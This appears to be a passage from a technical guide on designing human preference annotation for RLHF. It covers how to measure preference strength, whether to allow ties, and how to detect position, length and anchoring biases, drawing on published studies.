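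Annotators also place their cut-offs differently. One may reserve "much better" for factual errors while another uses it for any obvious winner, and training, temperament and recent examples can all shift these cut-offs. This may be part of why one of HelpSteer3's two labeling firms produced so many more "slightly better" answers than the other. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement before filtering was 0.489 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. That figure combines disagreement about strength and direction.

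OpenAI interpreted the confidence scale separately for each labeler. Its researchers found the confidence level above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time, which required them to label some of the same comparisons themselves. These thresholds made answers comparable across labelers, but only as a measure of reliability.

### What binary comparisons cannot settle

A team could avoid these difficulties by collecting only directions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this loses something training needs, because improving a model on one prompt can make it worse on another. They treat training as a choice among feasible models, meaning those close enough to the starting model and within reach of its network. The developer has a preference over whole models. If it satisfies four standard axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity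 and independence), it can be written as a sum over prompts and responses:

```
value(π) = Σ_x Σ_y  π(y | x) · r(x, y)
```

Multiplying every score r by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, doesn't change which model is best. Any other change to the scores alters the preference. It is therefore meaningful to say that the gap between two responses to one prompt is ten times the gap between two responses to another, but a binary label gives only the sign of each gap.

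Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only binary comparisons can return the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models, however many comparisons it receives. Their proof uses only two feasible models. Model A gives the better answer to a medical prompt, Model B gives the better answer to a request for a poem, and they behave identically on all other prompts.

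Two developers might both prefer Model A's medical answer and Model B's poem. The first values the better medical answer at 10 and the better poem at 1, so prefers Model A overall. The second values them at 1 and 10, so prefers Model B. Their binary labels are identical, so any algorithm using only these labels must choose the same model for both developers. That choice is wrong for one of them, and collecting more labels of the same kind cannot fix it.

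The result holds only if there is a trade-off. If some feasible model gave the better answer in both cases, both developers would choose it and binary labels would be enough. To show that trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests that trade-offs occur, but a pair's loss can also rise because its label is wrong or because the model generalized badly.

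A second assumption is that every label correctly records which response the person prefers. If labels are noisy, the Bradley-Terry model can infer how strong a preference is from how often one response wins. Whitfill and Slocum reply that corrections to an obvious spelling mistake and to dangerous medical advice would both win almost every vote, so the model would treat them as equally important. This objection is strong because a large fitted gap may show only that people agree on which response is better.

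Their other arguments against Bradley-Terry are weaker. They point out that datasets usually contain one vote per pair, but a reward model can combine votes from many similar pairs. They also say that Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution, which annotators' stated values don't follow. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in each choice and nothing about how gaps are distributed across pairs, so those values don't test it.

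### Asking annotators to name a price

Whitfill and Slocum measure preference strength by willingness to pay. Their labelers ranked two responses and then entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. These answers have a meaningful unit, unlike the steps of a verbal scale, because five dollars is five times one dollar. Some labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement set to 1, and the dataset includes both kinds of answer.

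The dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgments of responses taken from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogues. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made the judgments for roughly $15 an hour plus bonuses for accuracy. They reported anecdotally that naming a price made each judgment take about 6 to 10% longer. Only one labeler judged each training pair. On a small shared set, agreement between labelers was about 67%.

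One of two published examples has a high value of 6.34. The prompt asks for common data structures. The preferred response lists several, while the other consists entirely of "#NAME?", the error a spreadsheet shows when it can't read a formula, so it may have been corrupted during data processing. The second example has a value of 0.13, and both responses adequately explain the term "nuclear family".

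To train on these values, Whitfill and Slocum replace DPO's loss with a squared error. With w as the stated value, the loss for their method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), is

```
loss = ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) )
       − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )
       − w )²
```

The first two terms are DPO's implied reward gap. If training starts from the reference model, that gap is 0 and each pair's initial weight is proportional to w, whereas ordinary DPO gives every pair the same initial weight. CDPO raises the gap until it reaches w and lowers it if it goes further. A pair valued at 0.13 therefore changes the model very little.

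Whitfill and Slocum also prove that fitting a reward model to such values with squared error leads to the most preferred feasible model. The proof assumes that the data cover every pair of responses to every prompt and that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person answering. CDPO has the same solution under DPO's usual assumptions. No real dataset meets the coverage condition, so experiments are needed to show whether prices help in practice.

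### How well the prices worked

In the most direct test, Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers gave binary preferences and prices for the three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each adjusted one number that set the mixture of the two models, and a method succeeded if it gave more weight to the preferred model. CDPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7 points with a standard error of 1.4.

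The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, counting both as right in the 12 cases where the labeler was indifferent. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that prices can resolve trade-offs that binary labels leave unresolved, but the setting was built to contain such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several labeling setups and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the size of the advantage is less certain. Labelers who had just priced three differences may also have added up those prices when asked for an overall preference.

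In a second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum took preference strengths from a reward model, so the labels had no human noise. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, and scored the results by simulated reward. CDPO's mean reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows how much accurate strength labels could help.

A third experiment trained the same model on the human prices:

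| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, CDPO ranked about as many pairs correctly as DPO, but did better on important ones and worse on style. Both methods performed poorly in absolute terms. They were close to guessing on held-out pairs and lost more than 94% of their Arena-Hard comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum accurately report almost 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, but the difference is 2.1 percentage points, and they give no margin of error.

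The results also depended heavily on β. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At β = 0.25, both ranked 34% correctly, well below chance. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at every setting tested, but the size of its advantage is hard to estimate. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods differed by less than half a point.

### Do the numbers have to come from annotators?

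The labelers never had to pay the prices they named, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. Doubling every price would leave the same model preferred, but exaggerating more on some subjects than others could change which model is preferred. Labelers could name a large sum for a safety improvement without paying it, so some prices may reflect what they think they should value.

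Prices are also hard to compare between people, since a dollar matters more to some than to others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it assumes that differences matter equally to each labeler on average. The division would remove a real difference if one labeler happened to receive more serious prompts.

A developer could also set the weights directly, since the preference in the theorem is the developer's. For example, the developer could decide that medical prompts count ten times as much as requests for poems. That would supply the information missing from the two-prompt proof without requiring any numbers from annotators. The chosen weights may also reflect the developer's priorities better than prices from five annotators would.

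Weighting prompts by type isn't enough, though, because one pair of medical answers may differ by a fatal dose and another by a comma, and both pairs would get the same weight. The developer would also need a measure of severity for each pair, which annotators could supply by marking the kind of error they found. The theorem shows that a training method needs information beyond binary labels, but not that this information has to be a price or come from annotators.

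### Comparing preferences with each other

Annotators can provide strength information without using numbers or verbal grades. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing two preference pairs and asking which preference is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

```
r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)
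```

The two pairs can come from different prompts, so the answer gives the kind of information that the theorem shows is missing. In the two-prompt example, asking whether the medical improvement is larger than the improvement in the poem would settle which model is better. One such answer cannot show whether a large improvement outweighs two smaller ones. But under reasonable assumptions, enough of these comparisons determine the scores up to a common multiplier and constant.

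Chittepu and colleagues turn each answer into a loss by using the weaker pair's current reward gap as a margin for the stronger pair:

```
loss = −log σ( gap of stronger pair − gap of weaker pair )
```

The method holds the weaker pair's gap fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also limits the margin to between 0 and 10 and computes it from a slowly changing copy of the model, because unlimited margins made training unstable.

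For the main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues derived the answers from UltraFeedback scores, which AI judges assigned. They created 120,000 comparisons between preferences, twice the number of original pairs, using two sampling methods. With random sampling, strong preferences appear more often as the stronger one in a comparison. Iterative sampling makes every preference the stronger one equally often. The table shows results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

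| Training method | UltraFeedback test accuracy | RewardBench score | Win rate over plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | n/a |
| DPO with the score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Preferences over preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% |

RewardBench tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. The win rates come from a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. Random sampling produced the best responses, but its lead over using the score differences directly is about as large as the reported uncertainty. Iterative sampling was much more accurate on the test pairs but produced worse responses. It ranked more of the weak preferences correctly and fewer of the strong ones.

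Chittepu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini judge which preferences were stronger, using 5,000 original pairs. Random sampling won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, and DPO with score differences as margins won 56.9%. Test accuracy and RewardBench scores barely differed from those of plain DPO.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested the method with wrong answers. When they reversed answers uniformly at random, win rates fell, which suggests that the strength information helps. But when they mostly reversed comparisons between preferences of similar strength, performance held steady or improved. Accuracy with iterative sampling rose from 80.6% to 84.3% as these errors increased. They suggest that the errors keep the model from fitting weak preferences too closely. If so, some of the method's benefit may come from the form of the loss rather than from accurate information about strength.

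No human annotators took part in these experiments. Chittepu and colleagues argue that one binary judgment is more natural than a numerical grade, which is plausible. But a person would have to keep two prompts and four responses in mind, and might find it hard to compare an improvement in code with one in a poem. Reusing pairs the annotator has just judged would at least reduce the reading.

### Response times and vote shares

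An annotation tool could also estimate preference strength without an extra question by recording how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. But response time also depends on reading speed, text length and interruptions, so a five-second answer from one annotator may reflect the same strength of preference as a twenty-second answer from another.

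Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, address this by using only the order of the times within a group, such as one annotator's answers. Suppose the same person made one choice quickly and another slowly. With s1 and s2 as the reward gaps for the fast and slow choices, the method trains the reward model to make this probability high:

```
e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2 + 1)  ×  e^s2 / (e^s2 + 1)
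```

The first factor increases as the gap for the faster choice grows. The second equals σ(s2), the Bradley-Terry probability of the slower choice. If a group contains only one comparison, only a factor of the second kind remains, and the method becomes ordinary reward-model training. Teams can therefore mix pairs with and without a strength signal.

On simulated data, Kaufmann and colleagues' method, which uses response times, needed 61 to 83% as many comparisons as Bradley-Terry training to do equally well. With all 50 training comparisons, its accuracy was 77.7 to 82.1%, depending on how they simulated people's choices, compared with 76.3 to 77.7% for Bradley-Terry. When they put simulated annotators of different speeds into one group, the method's accuracy fell to between 69.9 and 73.3%, which was worse than ignoring response times.

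They also tested three signals on MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per pair. Each result is an average over 30 training runs, evaluated on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark:

- Agreement among the four annotators improved the score by 3 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training.
- Stated strength, which annotators gave as "slight" or "clear", improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
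- Response time performed poorly, even after grouping answers by annotator and text length.

MultiPref may be an unusually hard case for response times because the recorded time also included judging separate qualities and writing justifications. Logging when annotators first make a choice could give a cleaner signal, but Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations cannot show whether this would work on long responses, where reading may take up most of the time.

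The result for stated strength was weak because the method can order two comparisons only if the same annotator gave them different grades, and there were only two grades, unevenly distributed. A scale with more steps might help. The experiment tests one way of using a two-step scale, so it doesn't show that strength labels are useless.

Vote share, the proportion of annotators who prefer a response, was the most useful signal. However, it measures agreement rather than strength of preference, and it is imprecise with few votes. If 70% of people prefer a response, the vote share among four annotators has a standard error of about 23 percentage points.

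Measuring preference strength by annotator agreement costs extra because each pair needs several annotations. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement to match Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair had four annotations. A team collecting new data could spend the same money on four times as many pairs with one annotation each, and the experiment did not compare the two options.

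### Sliders

A slider from "A is much better" to "B is much better" records the same perceived difference as a verbal scale, but in finer steps. A slider with 101 positions can record up to 6.7 bits per answer, compared with 2.6 for six verbal options. The extra detail is useful only if annotators would put the slider in roughly the same place when judging the same pair again. Annotators may also use different parts of the range, and a move from 50 to 60 may not reflect the same change in preference as a move from 90 to 100.

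Whitfill and Slocum's price box also allows fine gradations, but it gives them a unit. None of the experiments described above compared a slider with either a price or a verbal scale, and Lambert notes that researchers have not studied the effects of subtle interface changes well. Until someone runs that comparison, a team that uses a slider could use its positions only to rank each annotator's own answers, as Kaufmann and colleagues do with response times, without assuming that a given distance on the slider means the same thing for every annotator.

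### Choosing a strength question

A short verbal scale is a reasonable default, since it takes little extra effort and separates predictable preferences from doubtful ones. The instructions should give examples of each step on the scale and distinguish confidence from the size of the difference. The dataset should store each answer with an annotator ID so that later users can correct for differences in where annotators draw the line between steps.

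Asking for prices or for comparisons between preferences makes more sense when the model must trade improvements on some prompts against losses on others. A team could start with a small sample, asking annotators to compare pairs marked "better" with pairs from other prompts marked "much better". If annotators often judge the "much better" preference to be the weaker one, the labels are a poor guide to those trade-offs, and training should not treat them as a common scale.

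## Deciding whether annotators may answer with a tie

Annotators will sometimes find neither of two responses better. HelpSteer3's annotators had no tie option, while about 31% of the combined comparison labels from Bansal and colleagues' workers were ties. Forcing a choice gives a team more pairs to train on, but some of those labels will record preferences the annotators don't have.

### Five reasons not to pick a winner

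An annotator who names no winner may mean any of the following:

| Answer | Example | Use of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | One reply is "You're welcome!" and the other is "My pleasure!" | Keep it as a tie |
| Equally bad | Both responses name Sydney as the capital of Australia | Keep it as a tie, but don't use either response as a good example |
| Cannot tell | The user asks for a summary of an attached report, and the annotator can't see the report | Supply the report or drop the pair |
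| Not qualified to judge | Two programs in Rust go to someone who doesn't know the language | Send the pair to someone who does |
| Skipped | The annotator's shift ends before they have read both responses | Show the pair to someone else |

The first example comes from Anthropic's dialogue data, where every pair has a winner. *Amulet* (2025), a study of AI judges, found the example and calls for a "tie" label in such datasets.

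A tie trains the reward model to give two responses nearly the same reward, whether they are equally good or equally bad, so the reward model can't learn the difference from the tie alone. The developer still needs to know whether both responses were bad, because that shows the language model handles the prompt poorly. Such a pair may also need a third, correct response before it is worth training on.

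"Cannot tell" and "not qualified" don't measure the difference in quality between two responses. If an annotator who doesn't know Rust is asked to compare two Rust programs, one of them might delete the user's files, and storing "not qualified" as a tie would teach the model to score them equally. Skips contain no judgment, but a team should still count them. If annotators mostly skip long conversations, the finished dataset will contain too few long conversations.

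Even recent answer sets merge some of these. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option covers pairs in which both answers are wrong as well as items that nobody could judge reliably. Merging them does less harm there than it would elsewhere, because annotators saw a reference answer and judged mainly on correctness.

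Ties also differ from split votes, such as those that average to a score of 0 in HelpSteer3. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes ties as shared indifference and argues that they are neither disagreement nor noise.

### The case for forced choice

If ties are allowed, an annotator who earns a fixed amount per item can choose one without reading closely. Requiring a choice gives them a reason to look for a difference. It also keeps pairs that would otherwise be marked as ties, which the usual loss functions can't use. If annotators do notice small differences, their forced answers will be right more often than wrong.

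Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, tested part of this argument on an AI judge that compared images. They gave it pairs that people had already labeled, some of them as ties, and ran it with and without a tie option. With the option, its answers were as follows:

| Human label | Judge agreed with the human winner | Judge chose the other image | Judge called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image better | 55.8% | 6.2% | 37.9% |
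| Second image better | 54.0% | 6.8% | 39.2% |
| Tie | n/a | n/a | 65.4% |

On pairs where humans had picked a winner, the judge was right 54.9% of the time when it could answer with a tie and 83.9% when it could not. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to "laziness bias", meaning that the judge used ties to avoid difficult reasoning.

The results also fit a more favorable reading of the ties. When the judge could call a tie but named a winner, it was right about 89% of the time. If it kept those answers when forced to choose, it must have been right on about 75% of the pairs it had previously called ties. That is much better than guessing, so the tie option did hide useful information. But these forced answers were less reliable than the rest, and a dataset of forced choices would not show which ones they were.

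The accuracy figures leave out pairs that people called ties. A judge without a tie option must get these pairs wrong unless it can report ties some other way. If they were counted, the judge with the tie option would be more accurate overall if ties exceeded about 31% of the data. To record ties, Li and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting answers as a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

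The experiment doesn't show how often human annotators use ties to save effort. To find out, a team could randomly assign annotators to a screen with or without a tie option, and include pairs with a known winner. If the tie option mainly encourages careless reading, ties should be common even on those pairs.

### The case against forced choice

Without a tie option, an annotator who finds two responses equally good must still choose one, and the record then looks like any other preference. Repeated votes don't always expose the problem. If five annotators are indifferent and each picks at random, they will all agree on 1 pair in 16 and split four to one on another 5 in 16, which many teams would accept as a clear majority.

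Annotators who can't answer with a tie may choose between equally good responses at random, which mostly adds noise, or by some irrelevant feature, such as length. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pairs are true ties, and annotators choose the longer response in 60% of them. Those ties then produce 1,200 labels for the longer response and 800 for the shorter one, so a model can learn to favor length from pairs where it made no difference to quality.

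Language models can give very uneven answers when forced to choose. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about preference lists with ties, including some questions that had no definite answer. When the "uncertain" option was removed, almost all of the "uncertain" answers became "yes". People may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that their forced answers will cancel out.

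The extra pairs may also be worth less than they seem. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for how many votes it takes to detect a preference reliably:

```
n ≈ 2.63 / δ²
```

Here δ is how far the true share of votes for one side lies from one half. The rule assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real preference. It requires about 42 votes if 75% of people prefer one side, and about 1,050 if 55% do. A single forced choice between nearly equal responses therefore means very little, but a large number of them can be informative.

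How many ties a team would be suppressing depends on what it asks. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, reports how often people called a tie on each of five criteria. These are the rates for three of its seven languages:

| Criterion | English | Hindi | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 52.4% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Naturalness | 46.5% | 2.5% | 95.1% |
| Truthfulness | 85.7% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
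| Safety | 96.0% | 85.5% | 99.0% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

Most pairs tied on safety, probably because both responses were harmless. If the English annotators had not been allowed to answer with a tie, nearly all of their safety labels would have been arbitrary. Forcing a choice would have affected the overall judgments much less. The rate of naturalness ties also varied by language, from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French. This gap may reflect how each group understood "tie" as much as the quality of the responses.

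### What a draw shows about two models

Public arenas collect many ties. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks a winner or declares a tie. The arena then updates both models' ratings. A tie normally moves the ratings closer together, on the assumption that the models performed equally well.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three arena datasets: text chat (106,000 battles), web search (24,000) and questions about images (30,000). In each, 30 to 40% of the battles were draws. The researchers took the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws when scoring the predictions.

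Ignoring draws improved accuracy on a difficult three-way prediction by a relative 0.5 to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. With Bradley-Terry ratings on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come simply from making fewer updates.

Tang and colleagues suspected that draws depend more on the query than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The most subjective queries produced fewer draws, and no other rating made a significant difference.

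When nearly any model can answer a question, a tie on it is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. Two models that both name the capital of France correctly have given equally good answers, but one may still be far better at mathematics. Suppose one model wins 70% of the battles that have a winner, and 35% of all battles are ties on easy questions. Counting each tie as half a win lowers its win rate to 63%, which makes the models look closer in ability than they are.

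The study gives a reason not to treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally capable. But preference training depends on the responses, and the study doesn't show that the two responses differed in quality, so a draw on an easy query may be an accurate label for that pair.

Some direct evidence suggests that ties reflect the content of the responses. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to list the facts that a good answer to each search query should contain, then scored both responses on how many they covered. In battles that people called ties, the score differences clustered around zero. However, factual coverage is only one part of quality, and people may call a tie for other reasons.

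Studies also disagree on whether evenly matched models tie more often. Tang and colleagues found almost no relationship between ties and the difference in ratings, apart from slightly fewer ties in the most uneven tenth of battles. Lee, also using Chatbot Arena data, found that ties were concentrated among pairs of models with nearly even win rates. The disagreement may be partly because Lee measured closeness from the votes between each pair of models, whereas Tang and colleagues used each model's overall rating.

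Tang and colleagues' analysis has a single category for draws. In Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' search data, visitors called 20.5% of single-turn battles a tie and marked both responses as bad in another 11.4%. Easy queries could produce more ties and hard queries more "both bad" votes, and combining the two would partly hide both effects. The difficulty ratings also came from one AI model, and none of the data records why visitors chose a draw.

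### AI judges call too few ties or too many

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge the search battles. It declared 4.25% of them ties, while people left 31.9% without a winner. By the paper's counts, GPT-4.1 picked a winner in roughly 90% of the battles people left undecided.

The prompt probably explains some of this gap. GPT-4.1 was instructed to call a tie if both responses cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, and it had no option to say that both were bad. People had that option and were not given the rule about ties. The comparison therefore shows how this judge behaved with this prompt, and a broader definition of a tie might have produced more ties.

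In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) found errors in both directions. They gave 12 open models 13,952 pairs of arguments that crowd workers had already compared for logic, rhetoric and contribution to the debate. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Tie". The ranges below cover the three criteria.

| Judge | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| People | 14.4–17.6% |
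| Llama-70B, all prompts | 0.6–4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, plain prompt | 55.4–80.6% |
| Mistral-7B, prompt listing detailed criteria | 74.0–92.1% |
| Mistral-7B, prompt with three worked examples | 1.0–63.0% |

Getting a judge to call fewer ties doesn't necessarily improve its judgments. When Mistral-7B judged logic, adding worked examples cut its ties from 80.6% to 1.0%, but it then chose the second argument 94.6% of the time. For rhetoric, it chose the first argument 85.3% of the time. People chose the first and second arguments about equally often.

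Averaged over the three criteria, the examples raised Mistral-7B's agreement with human labels from 27% to 39%. People seldom call ties, so a judge that names a winner will agree with them more often, even if it chooses poorly. But the correlation between Mistral-7B's ranking of the arguments and the human ranking fell from 0.23 to 0.08, though results with the examples varied widely between criteria. A team testing an AI judge should therefore check its tie rate and how often it favors each position, as well as its overall agreement with people.

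### A recommended set of answers

For most projects, annotators should have these options:

- Response A is better, or Response B is better, followed by a question about strength
- Both are about equally good
- Both are about equally bad
- I can't tell from the information shown
- I'm not qualified to judge this
- Skip, on a separate button with space for a reason

The instructions should define a tie in practical terms, for example as a case where the annotator wouldn't mind which of the two responses a user received. They should neither encourage nor discourage ties. The words "Use Sparingly" on Bansal and colleagues' screen discouraged them. If annotators judge several criteria, the dataset should store a separate answer for each.

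After an annotator marks either kind of tie, the team can ask which response they would choose if they had to. The team should store this answer in its own field. It can then use the forced answers if they are informative, drop them, or train with a model that gives ties their own probability. This adds one quick question for tied pairs only and preserves the distinction that was missing from Li and colleagues' forced choices.

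To check whether annotators use ties carefully, a team can mix in some pairs with an obvious winner and some that are nearly identical. An annotator who marks ties when the winner is obvious is probably not reading closely, while one who reports strong preferences between nearly identical responses may be inventing differences. Raw tie rates are a poor test of care unless annotators saw similar prompts, because easy prompts produce more ties.

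Forced choice is still reasonable for overall quality if the team has removed near-duplicates and collects enough votes per pair to use the vote share instead of a single hard label. The screen should show the responses in random order, and annotators should still be able to reject both, say they can't judge, or skip. Forced choice also suits an AI judge that sees each pair in both orders, as in Li and colleagues' method. Forced choice is unsuitable for narrow criteria such as safety, or if each pair will get only one vote.

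## Finding and reducing bias that the screen and instructions add

Even with a good set of answer options, annotators' choices can depend on things the team didn't mean to measure, such as which response they read last or how the guidelines describe a good answer. Random mistakes partly cancel out as a team collects more votes, but a bias pushes many votes in the same direction, so extra votes only make the wrong result look more certain. The most reliable way to find a bias is to vary one feature of the task at random and see whether the answers change.

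### Position on the screen

Annotators may favor the response they read last because it is fresher in their memory, or the one they read first because they read the other less carefully. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that Response 2 won more often than Response 1. The last column gives Response 2's share of the pairs that had a winner:

| | Response 1 ahead | Response 2 ahead | Response 2's share |
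|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences | 36.5% | 41.6% | 53.3% |
| Slight preferences | 14.8% | 18.5% | 55.6% |
| Stronger preferences | 21.7% | 23.1% | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 33.9% | 39.3% | 53.7% |

With 7,118 pairs that had a winner, the skew is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is largest among slight preferences, as you would expect from a weak position bias, which could change a nearly even choice but not an obvious one. However, Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. If those models were usually only a little better, that would also produce many extra slight wins. The skew in the helpfulness ratings fits this explanation, but annotators had both responses when they gave those ratings, so position may have affected the ratings too.

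Random order would separate the two explanations. If the software picks at random which model's response appears second, neither position gets better responses on average, and any remaining skew must come from position. A team can also show some pairs in both orders. For responses A and B, the position effect is

```
( P(second wins | A shown first) + P(second wins | B shown first) ) / 2 − 0.5
```

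Suppose response B beats response A 60% of the time when B appears second and 50% when B appears first. A then wins 50% of the time when it appears second, so the second response wins 55% of the time on average, 5 percentage points more than it would without a position effect. If B won 60% of the time in either position, the second response would win 60% of the time when it was B and 40% when it was A. That averages to 50%, so the position effect would be zero.

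Some annotators will change their answer after a swap simply because they are inconsistent, so a team should also repeat some pairs in the original order and check whether swapping causes more changes than repetition does. By Lee's rule, reliably detecting a skew as small as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference takes about 2,400 votes, so a few dozen swapped pairs would reveal only a large bias.

Other studies of human annotators found little or no position bias. *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese reward-modeling project, reports no significant position preference among its annotators. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score up to four Japanese translations side by side, and scores barely differed by position. AI judges need separate checks because the direction of their bias varies. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* favored the first response on average,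 while GPT-4o in *Cheems* favored the later one. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that even the order of the scores in a rubric can affect judgments.

Random order also remedies position bias by turning most of it into label noise. If one model's responses always appear second, a preference for the second position becomes a preference for that model's style. The reward model can learn this preference because its input doesn't include where each response appeared on the screen. The dataset should store the displayed order so that later users can check for a skew.

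### Length and formatting

Annotators may choose a longer response because it contains more of what they need, or only because it looks thorough. Headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, or only make it look more impressive. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want detail and sometimes ask for it, so a link between length and preference isn't necessarily a bias.

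Chosen and rejected responses can have similar average lengths. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes, chosen responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. But opposing effects can cancel out in an average. Annotators in *Cheems* tended to prefer the longer response when the gap was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was pronounced.

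To separate length from content, a team can write a second version of a response that adds only redundant phrases. If annotators choose the padded version more than half the time, length itself is influencing them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such edited pairs to compare reward models' choices with people's. A similar test for formatting would keep the words the same and change only the headings, bold text and lists. The annotation screen can also affect judgments of formatting, because annotators see stray asterisks and pound signs if it doesn't render Markdown. Wang and colleagues' guidelines called for the annotation tool to render it.

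A team can also check whether a reward model has learned to rely on length. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set of 1,000 response pairs from a public arena. In each pair, the person preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A model that always picked the longer response would get every pair wrong. Because the researchers selected only such pairs, the set cannot show how often people prefer shorter answers in general.

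Removing the link between length and preference entirely can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the training data by length made reward scores less dependent on length but also made the model less accurate. On prompts where annotators favored longer responses, the model's failure rate more than doubled. A better first step is to tell annotators to reward extra detail only if it helps the user, then repeat the padding test to see whether the instruction worked.

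### Anchoring on other responses and earlier scores

Anchoring occurs when something an annotator has just seen becomes the standard for the next judgment. An ordinary answer may look poor after an excellent one. An annotator may also keep their scores close to the first few they gave, or adjust a comparison to match ratings they have already entered.

Zouhar and colleagues measured how a translation's score changed when different competing translations appeared on the same screen. Stronger competitors lowered the score by about half a point out of 100. More similar competitors made almost no difference, about 0.2 points.

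The number of translations on the screen seems to have mattered much more. Every system's average score was higher when translators saw two translations at a time than when they saw one. The increases ranged from 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10.7 for Laniqo, the lowest-scoring system. With three translations, scores fell somewhat but stayed higher than with one. The human translation ranked fifth when shown alone and third when translators saw three at a time. Scores from different layouts are therefore not directly comparable, even on a scale that describes each range of scores in words.

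These results don't cover anchoring on items from earlier in a session. A team can test for this by giving each annotator the items in a different random order, then comparing the scores the same response gets after a strong item and after a weak one. It can also test whether ratings influence a later comparison by having a randomly chosen half of the annotators compare first and rate afterward. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators rated first, the combined preference was for one response over the other in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the ratings didn't fully determine the comparisons.

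Showing items in random order keeps anchoring from consistently favoring the same responses. It also helps to hide earlier scores, show a few practice items that cover the full range of quality, and let annotators go back and revise. Zouhar and colleagues' translators could revise a score if a later document changed their view of an earlier one.

### Fatigue

Tired annotators may read less and choose by length or position, or just press the tie button. The other biases would then grow over a session, even if the average answer looked normal. Zouhar and colleagues varied the order of their layouts so that learning effects would average out, which makes their comparison of layouts fairer but does not show how much annotators changed over time.

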